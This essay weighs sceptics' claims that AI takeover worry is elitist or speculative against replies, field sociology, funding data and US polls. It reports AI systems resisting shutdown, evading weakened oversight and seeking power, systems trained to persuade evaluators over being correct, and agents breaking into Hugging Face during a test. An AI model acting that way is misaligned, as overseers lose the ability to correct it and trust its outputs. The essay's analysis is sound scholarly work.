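# Is AI takeover an elite or speculative worry? The sceptics' case, the replies and the evidence

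## What AI takeover means and what its sceptics claim

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain, suddenly or gradually, enough power that humans can no longer direct or correct what happens. A related term, human disempowerment, means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its own future, even if people survive. Researchers who worry about takeover usually class it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people reject the worry. Some call it a preoccupation of the privileged, and some call it speculation. Others think that a takeover would change little because ordinary people already have little power, or that it could not happen because power is spread across too many institutions for anyone to seize it.

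*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A hospital that cannot run for a day without its software depends on that software, but its managers keep their power as long as they can switch to something else. Policy documents tend to use the term "loss of control" instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to AI systems that operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether people cede control passively or the systems undermine it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed definitions and found no common one, with some referring to control and others to oversight.

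### Three cases that share a name

People on the two sides of this debate often have different events in mind. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three.

In a sudden seizure of power, AI systems themselves take control and shut humans out. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the word "takeover" only for this case.

In a gradual loss of control, people and institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems that make them better or more cheaply, and the world grows too complex for anyone to take the decisions back. No system seizes control. Writers on gradual disempowerment are concerned with this case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, calls it "passive" loss of control and uses "active" loss of control for cases where systems work against oversight.

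A human group could also use AI to seize power. A junta with an army of obedient machines would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order. This is not strictly an AI takeover, since some humans would still be in control, but everyone else would lose power. It also requires AI that does what its controllers intend, which is the opposite of what a sudden seizure by AI systems requires.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one, a distinction that partly overlaps with these cases. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or cripples it beyond recovery. The usual cause is a misaligned superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field and pursues goals that its makers or the public did not intend. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller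 disruptions from many ordinary AI systems weaken society over years. The damage spreads through particular sectors at first, and harms in one sector worsen those in another, until some trigger causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Faked media have ruined public debate, automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has weakened trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, states are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional wars spread.

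The decisive hypothesis fits a sudden seizure of control reasonably well. The accumulative hypothesis is less like a gradual loss of control than it looks, because Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with no AI system in charge of anything. A gradual loss of control, by contrast, could leave the power on and the shops stocked. Neither the accumulative hypothesis nor a gradual loss of control requires a malicious AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

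Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the economies it disrupted recovered. Her distinction is useful even to a reader who doubts the scenario, because it connects present harms (the damage AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and loss of work) to existential ones. People in the debate usually set the two against each other. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, has since drawn on the distinction to argue that people in AI safety consider too narrow a range of mechanisms.

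### The case for worry in five steps

The standard argument concerns a sudden seizure. It runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems come to outperform people in more and more kinds of work. Bales points to two feedback loops that could speed this up: AI tools help engineers to build better AI, and profits from AI pay for more research. Diminishing returns could weaken both, as he grants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives seven months as the average time, since 2019, in which the length of task that AI agents can handle has doubled. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*.

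2. The makers of these systems cannot specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. A tamer case comes from an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct and no better at producing correct answers.

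3. Some sub-goals serve almost any goal. A system that picks its actions to bring about a result will do better with money, computing power and its own continued operation, whatever the result happens to be. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. No malice comes into it.

4. Companies, governments and armies deploy the systems widely. AI already drives cars, trades stocks and operates military drones. If such systems come to outnumber people and outperform them, much of the power they would need is power that people have handed to them.

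5. Correction fails. People notice that a system is not doing what they meant and try to shut it down or change its goals. Shutdown would stop the system from reaching its goal, so a system that pursues the goal competently has reason to prevent it. Oversight also gets weaker as systems improve, since, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the point, people may no longer notice or even understand the bad behaviour they are supposed to catch.

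Critics and defenders agree that much of the case for worrying about AI takeover rests on power-seeking by artificial agents. Thorstad's critical paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* names it as one leading ground for concern. Whether a system would seek power depends largely on how far its goals reach. Bales contrasts a trading system built to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, with one built to advise in the next minute on a single trade. Unlimited power would help the first system but be of almost no use to the second. Whether training will produce systems with such unlimited goals is an open empirical question. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts parts of the argument and partly because he expects people to act on the risk.

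Versions of the argument also differ in how much they assume. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs one in which AI improves itself so fast that it becomes a superintelligence, able to foresee and counter any human move. Bales's version requires only that many capable systems cooperate. Proving runaway self-improvement impossible would therefore answer the first version but not the second.

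Refuting the whole argument would not refute the other two cases. A gradual loss of control requires capable systems and wide deployment, but it can happen even if every system does exactly what its owner asked. If AI makers solve the problem of specifying goals, it becomes easier, if anything, for a human group to seize power.

### The dispute from 2014 to autumn 2026

The fear of AI takeover is much older than the technology. Kasirzadeh traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, and to warnings by the mathematicians Alan Turing in 1950 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. Professional opinion long leaned against this fear. In 2009, a panel set up by the main American association of AI researchers reported overall scepticism about runaway self-improvement and large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy (2021) reproduces the passage in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

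Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the worry about AI takeover systematically and brought it to a wide readership. In 2016 the scholar Kate Crawford raised the charge of elitism in a newspaper essay, arguing that the people who feared superintelligent machines were affluent white men, while biased machines were already harming other people.

The argument reached the general public in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, count more than 30,000 signatories and record an angry response from researchers who study the social effects of AI and thought the letter put speculative risks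 ahead of harms the industry was already causing. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, said he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The same month the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. AI company executives, academics, politicians and people from civil society signed it.

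Critics answered within weeks. In June 2023 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, called talk of existential threat a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies. An editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encouraged a race between nations and let a small group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation. Swoboda and colleagues observe that such criticism appeared mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media and seldom in scholarly work. Academic readers therefore often encounter the sceptics' case as reconstructed by people who do not hold it.

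By autumn 2026, official documents addressed the worry, but experts still disagreed about it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that providers must assess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention. The report predates that summer's incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI and METR both described the break-in in August. In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The lead author works for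 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025 and leaves out passive loss of control, so it doesn't settle whether control could be lost gradually.

### The sceptics' four claims

The sceptics' first claim is that the worry about AI takeover is elitist. They say the people who voice it are mostly wealthy, highly educated white men from a few institutions who are rarely affected by AI's present harms, and that their focus on takeover draws attention and money away from the people AI is hurting now.

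Other sceptics call the worry speculative. They argue that no one has seen a takeover or a system able to carry one out, and that the case for expecting one rests on a series of conjectures about machines that do not exist. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, expressed a similar doubt from within the industry.

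Sceptics also claim that ordinary people have little power to lose, because corporations, states and the rich already make the decisions that shape their lives. On this view, a takeover would replace one set of remote rulers with another.

Finally, some sceptics claim that power is too dispersed for any machine or dictator to seize, because governments, courts, armies, firms and millions of individuals each hold a part of it.

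The claims about speculation and dispersal bear on how likely a takeover is, and the claim about having little to lose bears on how much it would matter. The charge of elitism concerns who sets the priorities. It could be entirely accurate about the people who worry even if a takeover were likely, although a narrow group may well misjudge which dangers come first. Yampolskiy, who is openly hostile to the sceptics, sorts their objections into six categories (priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and a miscellaneous remainder). None of the objections he lists by name is that ordinary people have little power to lose.

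### Two meanings of "power is already distributed"

Sceptics with very different politics say that power is already distributed, but they can mean opposite things. Some mean that so many actors hold a share of power that no single one can take it all, which is a reason to think a takeover would fail. Others mean that power has already been shared out and ordinary people got next to nothing, which is a reason not to care if a takeover succeeded. Chin and colleagues report a stronger version of this second view, that humans never had control and so cannot lose it.

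Their own analysis helps to distinguish the two. They argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A cleaner with no influence over her country's trade policy may still decide where she lives, whom she marries and whether to turn up for work. Saying that "people" have or lack power is therefore unclear unless we specify which people and at what level.

Both meanings can be true at once. Rival states, giant firms and armed forces could share the large decisions and block one another at every turn, while the cleaner has no say in any of them. Power would then be dispersed among the powerful, and people like her would have none. This position is consistent, but it offers her little protection, because her safety depends on rivalry between people who do not answer to her. It also barely addresses a gradual loss of control, in which each rival could separately hand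 its decisions to AI without anyone needing to conquer the rest.

The two meanings conflict in two situations. The first is when the "others" who hold power are few and act together. Dispersal would then be no obstacle, because whoever captured that small group would have captured nearly all the power. The second is when ordinary people are part of what prevents a takeover. Dispersed power often seems a convincing safeguard because rulers need millions of people to work, pay taxes, vote and obey, and those people can refuse. If dock workers could stop a takeover by refusing to load ships, then they hold real power now, and they would lose it if machines loaded the ships instead.

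## Who raises the alarm: documents and fieldwork on the charge of elitism

The charge of elitism is at least ten years old, and people who agree on little else have made it. Critics on the left say fear of AI takeover helps technology companies dodge accountability, while investors and officials on the right say it helps the same companies obtain favourable regulation.

### The charge in its authors' words

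Kate Crawford's 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, was an early and influential statement of the charge. Warnings by Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. Crawford called all this a distraction from the sexism and racism already in the algorithms that employers and courts use. In a passage quoted by the website Boing Boing, she suggested that for the affluent white men who spoke loudest about superintelligence, the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator".

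Her idea seems to be that a man near the top of every hierarchy he knows has trouble imagining any serious danger other than something that rises above him. This is a guess about psychology, and she words it as one by saying "perhaps".

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, made the point more sharply in 2023, just after Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Hinton had told CNN that the ideas of Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020 over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* (2023), Whittaker paraphrased this as "Those aren't existential to me". She imagined a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI start-ups, unaffected by discrimination. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.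 Whittaker added that the people who had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns were generally women, particularly Black women and women of colour, and that she had seen no support from Hinton when companies punished them for it.

Part of this quarrel is over the word "existential", which Whittaker uses for threats to particular people's lives and Hinton uses for threats to the survival of the species. A wrongful denial of medical care can be existential in her sense without affecting humanity's prospects. But she is right that prominent worriers rank threats to the species above threats to particular people. Silva and Oduro (2026) give two examples in *Whose Safety?*. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that the possible replacement of humans as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute,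 answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that once we are all extinct, the other issues cease to matter.

Gebru's own criticism is of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she described it as "an overwhelmingly white male group" with alarming influence. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced the movement's origins and grouped it with six other ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. The others range from transhumanism, the hope of re-engineering human beings, to longtermism, a moral concern for the very far future.

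Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most kinds of mental work, descend from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They say that the old prejudices survive among those who build AGI, that the builders' systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that the language of "safety" lets the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, rather than on AGI.

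This genealogy covers too many people to explain why some of them fear takeover. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who mocks the fear, once called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. If the same family of ideas leads some people to dread superintelligence and others to look forward to it, a person's connection to those ideas does not show that the dread is unreasonable. The advice to leave AGI alone is also close to what many people who fear takeover want.

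At a panel in Detroit, the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom called the promise of an AI future "a collective anxiety" of very wealthy people about how well they will be able to control everyone else, as Wilkins (2025) reported in *Professor Warns That the Wealthy Are Trying to Use AI to Seize Control of Everything*. She objects to the claim that the future is already settled and answers it with refusal. She expects the rich to use AI to strip people of power, so her remarks are a warning about a human group seizing power through AI.

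On the right, the complaint is about regulation. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen borrowed an economist's account of Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol on principle, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. He argued that AI has Baptists, who sincerely fear catastrophe, and bootleggers, executives who would profit if regulation kept start-ups and open-source projects out of the market. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of fear-mongering as a strategy for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own ends. Both men invest in technology companies, so they too have interests in this dispute.

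### What each charge would prove

These texts mix three accusations: that the people who warn of takeover are unrepresentative, that they gain if others believe them, and that their position in society lets them see some threats but not others.

If the people who warn of AI takeover are unrepresentative, then this small, highly educated group in California, London and Oxford has no mandate to decide which dangers humanity tackles first. But that wouldn't make a takeover any less likely, just as earthquakes are no less likely because seismologists are unrepresentative.

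An interest in the outcome would justify discounting what the speakers say, though even someone with a large and obvious interest may be telling the truth. When a chief executive says that his product might end the world, he makes it sound powerful, and he may invite rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A sensible listener would look for people who give the same warning without that interest, or against it. Hinton is a mixed case because he left Google to speak freely but, according to Whittaker, has money in AI start-ups.

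Crawford and Whittaker mainly make the accusation about position, which is the most interesting of the three. People tend to notice dangers that resemble ones they have met or can imagine meeting. If that happened here, we should expect gaps, such as harms to poor or Black people that the field overlooks. Finding them would show that the field's list of threats is incomplete, but removing takeover from the list would take a different argument. Position affects the critics too, since someone who has spent a career documenting harms that have already happened may be slow to believe in one that hasn't.

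The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Suppose a company that sells bottled water announces that a town's tap water contains lead. The company has an obvious motive, but a laboratory test can settle whether the claim is true. If the town has no laboratory and must rely on the company's word, the motive is one of the few pieces of evidence available.

Worry about AI takeover falls somewhere between these cases. Researchers can test whether present systems resist shutdown, but they cannot test a claim that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, which rests largely on judgement. The background of the people making such claims is fair evidence about how much weight to give them. A thousand similar estimates may be little better evidence than a handful if the people who gave them read the same books and talk to the same friends.

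Origins also matter for the agenda. A true warning still competes with other true warnings for money, researchers and ministers' time, and whoever ranks them makes a choice on behalf of people who had no part in it. (Whether worry about takeover really does crowd out worry about present harms is an empirical question.)

### How the field recruits and persuades

Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They mean a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which they say grew out of overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, based on observation of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. In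 an abstract for a seminar at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, Ahmed named four sites where the community builds itself up and spreads its ideas.

One is online community-building, through web forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds forums that debate the future of humanity. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers from the same forums. The student eventually realises that a single community has shaped most of these decisions, and that it also increasingly shapes how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

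The other three are AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Forecasting turns a vague expectation of powerful AI into dates and probabilities that people can argue over. Papers give the concern a technical form, and prizes pay newcomers to work on questions that the community has already framed. Each reinforces the others. For example, a forecast of early AGI makes a career in safety look urgent, and the people who choose that career write the next papers.

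Money made the community grow faster. Ahmed and colleagues date its move into the mainstream to 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the Future Fund of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Many of the grants went to organisations, researchers and media projects that extended the community's influence. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community survived. Its members already worked across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that this gives them a lasting say in how the world discusses AI. Tech Policy Press, in *Contesting AI Safety*, describes the same culture as driving much current research and policymaking.

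The study has limits as evidence for the charge of elitism. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and largely left aside parallel ones, including the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. They therefore cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields, many of which also have a canon, a jargon and a few generous patrons. An account of how a community forms its beliefs also does not show whether those beliefs are true. Nor was the setting neutral, since the paper appeared alongside the one by Gebru and Torres in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. In their introduction to the issue, which Hendrix (2024) quotes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that "a small cohort of industrialists" constrains what computer scientists can say in print.

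*Epistemic Norms* agrees that the community is close-knit and relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, document their claims and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders could challenge the work even if the community stayed close-knit.

### Who pays for and staffs AI safety

More recent reporting supports much of the description. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), government funding agencies have little interest in funding research on aligning AI with human values, so most non-profits in the field turn to donors who fear transformative AI. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals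 working on the transition to powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the outlet discloses.

That gives one donor a great deal of influence, but the sum is modest by the industry's standards. Transformer estimates that the computing power alone for training one leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The same organisations recur in the backgrounds of staff. METR, whose measurements of AI progress both sides cite, has a founder and several researchers from leading AI companies, and has hired from funding and recruiting organisations tied to effective altruism. Effective altruist donors also pay for much of the training of new researchers. Applications to one such training programme, MATS, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now close to Harvard's. Nobody seems to have a firm count of the whole workforce. In 2026 Mathieu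 Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, estimated it at fewer than 10,000 people worldwide, using a broad definition that includes work on risks from discrimination to loss of control.

Figures on background are older and less direct. Neil Dullaghan's 2019 survey of effective altruists found that they were predominantly white, male and aged 25 to 34. More than 90 per cent had a higher-education degree, and a fifth had attended one of the world's top 20 universities. The survey covers the whole movement, including people who work on malaria or animal welfare, so it gives only a rough indication of the backgrounds of AI safety researchers.

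Transformer's main concern is the quality of the research. Funders and researchers live and work in a few neighbourhoods of a few cities, and many post results without peer review on LessWrong, a forum popular with the community. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual conferences. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which committed scientists over-interpreted what their animals did. The group takes the risk seriously and wants stricter evidence for it. Of the criticisms of the field's make-up, the concern about research quality bears most directly on whether the field's claims are true.

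Critics have made related complaints. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a technical community that raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn public anxiety into political action. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that the field's ties to effective altruism and longtermism encouraged ideological uniformity and excluded outsiders. It also reports that the field has since broadened to include work on governance and on the safety of whole systems as well as single models.

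Silva and Oduro tried to measure the blind spot Crawford had alleged. They used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook ethics research. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

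Their definitions produce some of that result. The model had to assign each paper to a single class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, while that of safety listed dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore almost always count as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions were their main design decision, and defend the one for safety as the field's own. The 11 per cent is harder to explain away, since a paper on loss of control could easily have mentioned how losing control would affect people. But abstracts are short, and many of these papers are about technical methods, where authors may take the harm for granted.

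The pattern extends to the safety policies of AI companies, most of which have no trigger for discriminatory harm. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions: NVIDIA's policy, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers harm in ordinary use. This supports the accusation that people in the field overlook some threats, but it is no reason to think that loss of control, which the same policies cover, is imaginary.

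### A reply from the left

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who wrote a cover story on AI for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, thinks the left should take the risk seriously because of what it already believes about companies, and that this doesn't require trusting billionaires. Powerful systems that act on their own are profitable to build, and safety takes money and time. A company racing its competitors will spend less on safety than the danger warrants and leave the public to bear the risk, much as a polluter does.

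Lovely also answers the suspicion that executives talk about extinction to advertise their products or delay regulation. He grants in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* that there is "some truth to this". But he notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked about AI ending the world before he founded the company, and spoke much less about such dangers as he came closer to power and profit. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect him to give more of them once he had something to sell. OpenAI also announced a team to work out how to align a superintelligence and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. It disbanded the team within about a year, and Lovely cites a report that the team never received the computing power.

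The argument is good but incomplete. Early talk of danger could have helped a young company attract money and talent, and a mature one could do without it. The pattern has also changed since Lovely spoke. In July 2026 Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A critic could fairly ask what OpenAI stood to gain from such talk by then.

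The worry has also spread well beyond the companies and their donors. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. CAIS campaigns on the same issue, and people who sign open letters choose themselves, so the list doesn't measure public opinion as a poll would. The range of signatories still makes it harder to describe the worry as belonging to one subculture.

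### "Pacing the Frontier" and its two readings

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, 2026), and others joined afterwards.

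The list includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Of the signatories, 267 withheld their names.

On one reading, these people are frightened and mean what they say. They know the systems better than almost anyone, and a slowdown would threaten their salaries and shares. Axios describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that everyone slow down but none can risk doing so alone. That would explain why they appealed to a government. Some signatories also share the critics' concerns. Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher whose work Silva and Oduro cite in defining AI ethics, wrote that a mindless race stands in the way of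 technology that serves the public interest.

On the other reading, the letter demands so little that signing it required no sacrifice from the companies, and tools that they helped to design might one day hold back newcomers more than themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) and stresses that it asks for mechanisms to prepare for future coordination, with no change of pace now.

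The letter's timing invites suspicion. Shortly before it, Anthropic had called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. A crackdown would protect the public from some misuse and Anthropic from some competition, although the company said it had never sought a ban on models that anyone can download. Fortune (2026) adds that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials' concerns had delayed the full release of an OpenAI model. Companies facing such restrictions may simply prefer rules that they help to write.

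A few signatories raised the same suspicion themselves. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. He said he had signed so that people could work out better proposals before a crisis.

Behaviour is better evidence than signatures, but it has been mixed. Introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that Sun's reporting from inside Silicon Valley's AI circles documents researchers who see some chance that their technology will kill everyone and build it anyway. OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough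 to go on scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A pause costs a company far more than signing a letter does, but this one followed a public embarrassment, and a company with no fear of takeover might have done the same to limit the damage. Stronger evidence would be a company backing a rule that hurt it more than its rivals, or keeping up a pause while a competitor released a better model.

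## Surveys of who worries about AI takeover

Surveys in the United States find that large numbers of people outside technology fear AI takeover. This counts against one part of the charge of elitism, Crawford's suggestion that the fear belongs mainly to affluent white men in technology. But few of the people who share the fear put it near the top of their concerns, and the number who report it depends heavily on how pollsters word the question.

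### Likelihood, concern and priority

Survey questions about likelihood, concern and priority measure different things, although headline writers often treat them as the same. People can worry about something they think unlikely, as nervous flyers do, and they can expect something bad without giving it much thought.

Estimates of likelihood vary widely. In October 2025 a YouGov survey for Yahoo News asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent answered somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, so at least a tenth of the sample thought a loss of control likely but not the destruction of humanity. The magazine The Argument got a much lower figure when it polled 3,008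 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

More people express concern when a pollster raises the subject. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, in which most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people and even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

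The fear looks weakest when voters rank their priorities. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI off their list. Jain's title says these people "don't care", which is too strong, since a voter who can name only two issues may care about a third. Still, it is odd to expect human extinction and rank other issues above it. Some of these voters may think extinction is far off or can't be prevented, and others may only half believe the answer they gave.

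Most people also worry more about other risks from AI. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Human extinction came last among the listed risks, at 33 per cent, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Hoes and Gilardi also found in experiments that people worry more about present harms. So the critics are right that people who devote their careers to preventing takeover have unusual priorities.

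In the ABC poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Such individual dependence falls well short of humanity losing control, but it is part of what writers on gradual disempowerment fear. Many people who do not expect extinction may worry about something closer to gradual disempowerment.

### How wording changes the result

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent and the ABC poll's 33 per cent come from surveys published within weeks of each other. The difference in their questions explains the gap better than a sudden drop in Americans' fear does. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", while the ABC poll asked how high they thought the risk of extinction was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can sensibly be concerned about it without thinking the risk is high.

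The two totals also cover different ranges of answers. Quinnipiac's headline figure combines "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned". Those who were "very concerned" made up 38 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who told the ABC pollsters that the risk was high.

A survey for Politico has the same feature. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, and 17 per cent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gets its majority by including the moderate group. Without that group, the total is 37 per cent, so roughly a third of Americans seem to fear this strongly, and a clear majority fear it to some degree.

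### Income, sex, race, age, party and country

The most direct test of the charge compares people in technology with the general public. In early 2026 YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Of people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43 per cent were concerned, against 41 per cent of all adults. A 2023 YouGov survey did find more concern among people familiar with AI. Of those who often used AI tools, 63 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them.

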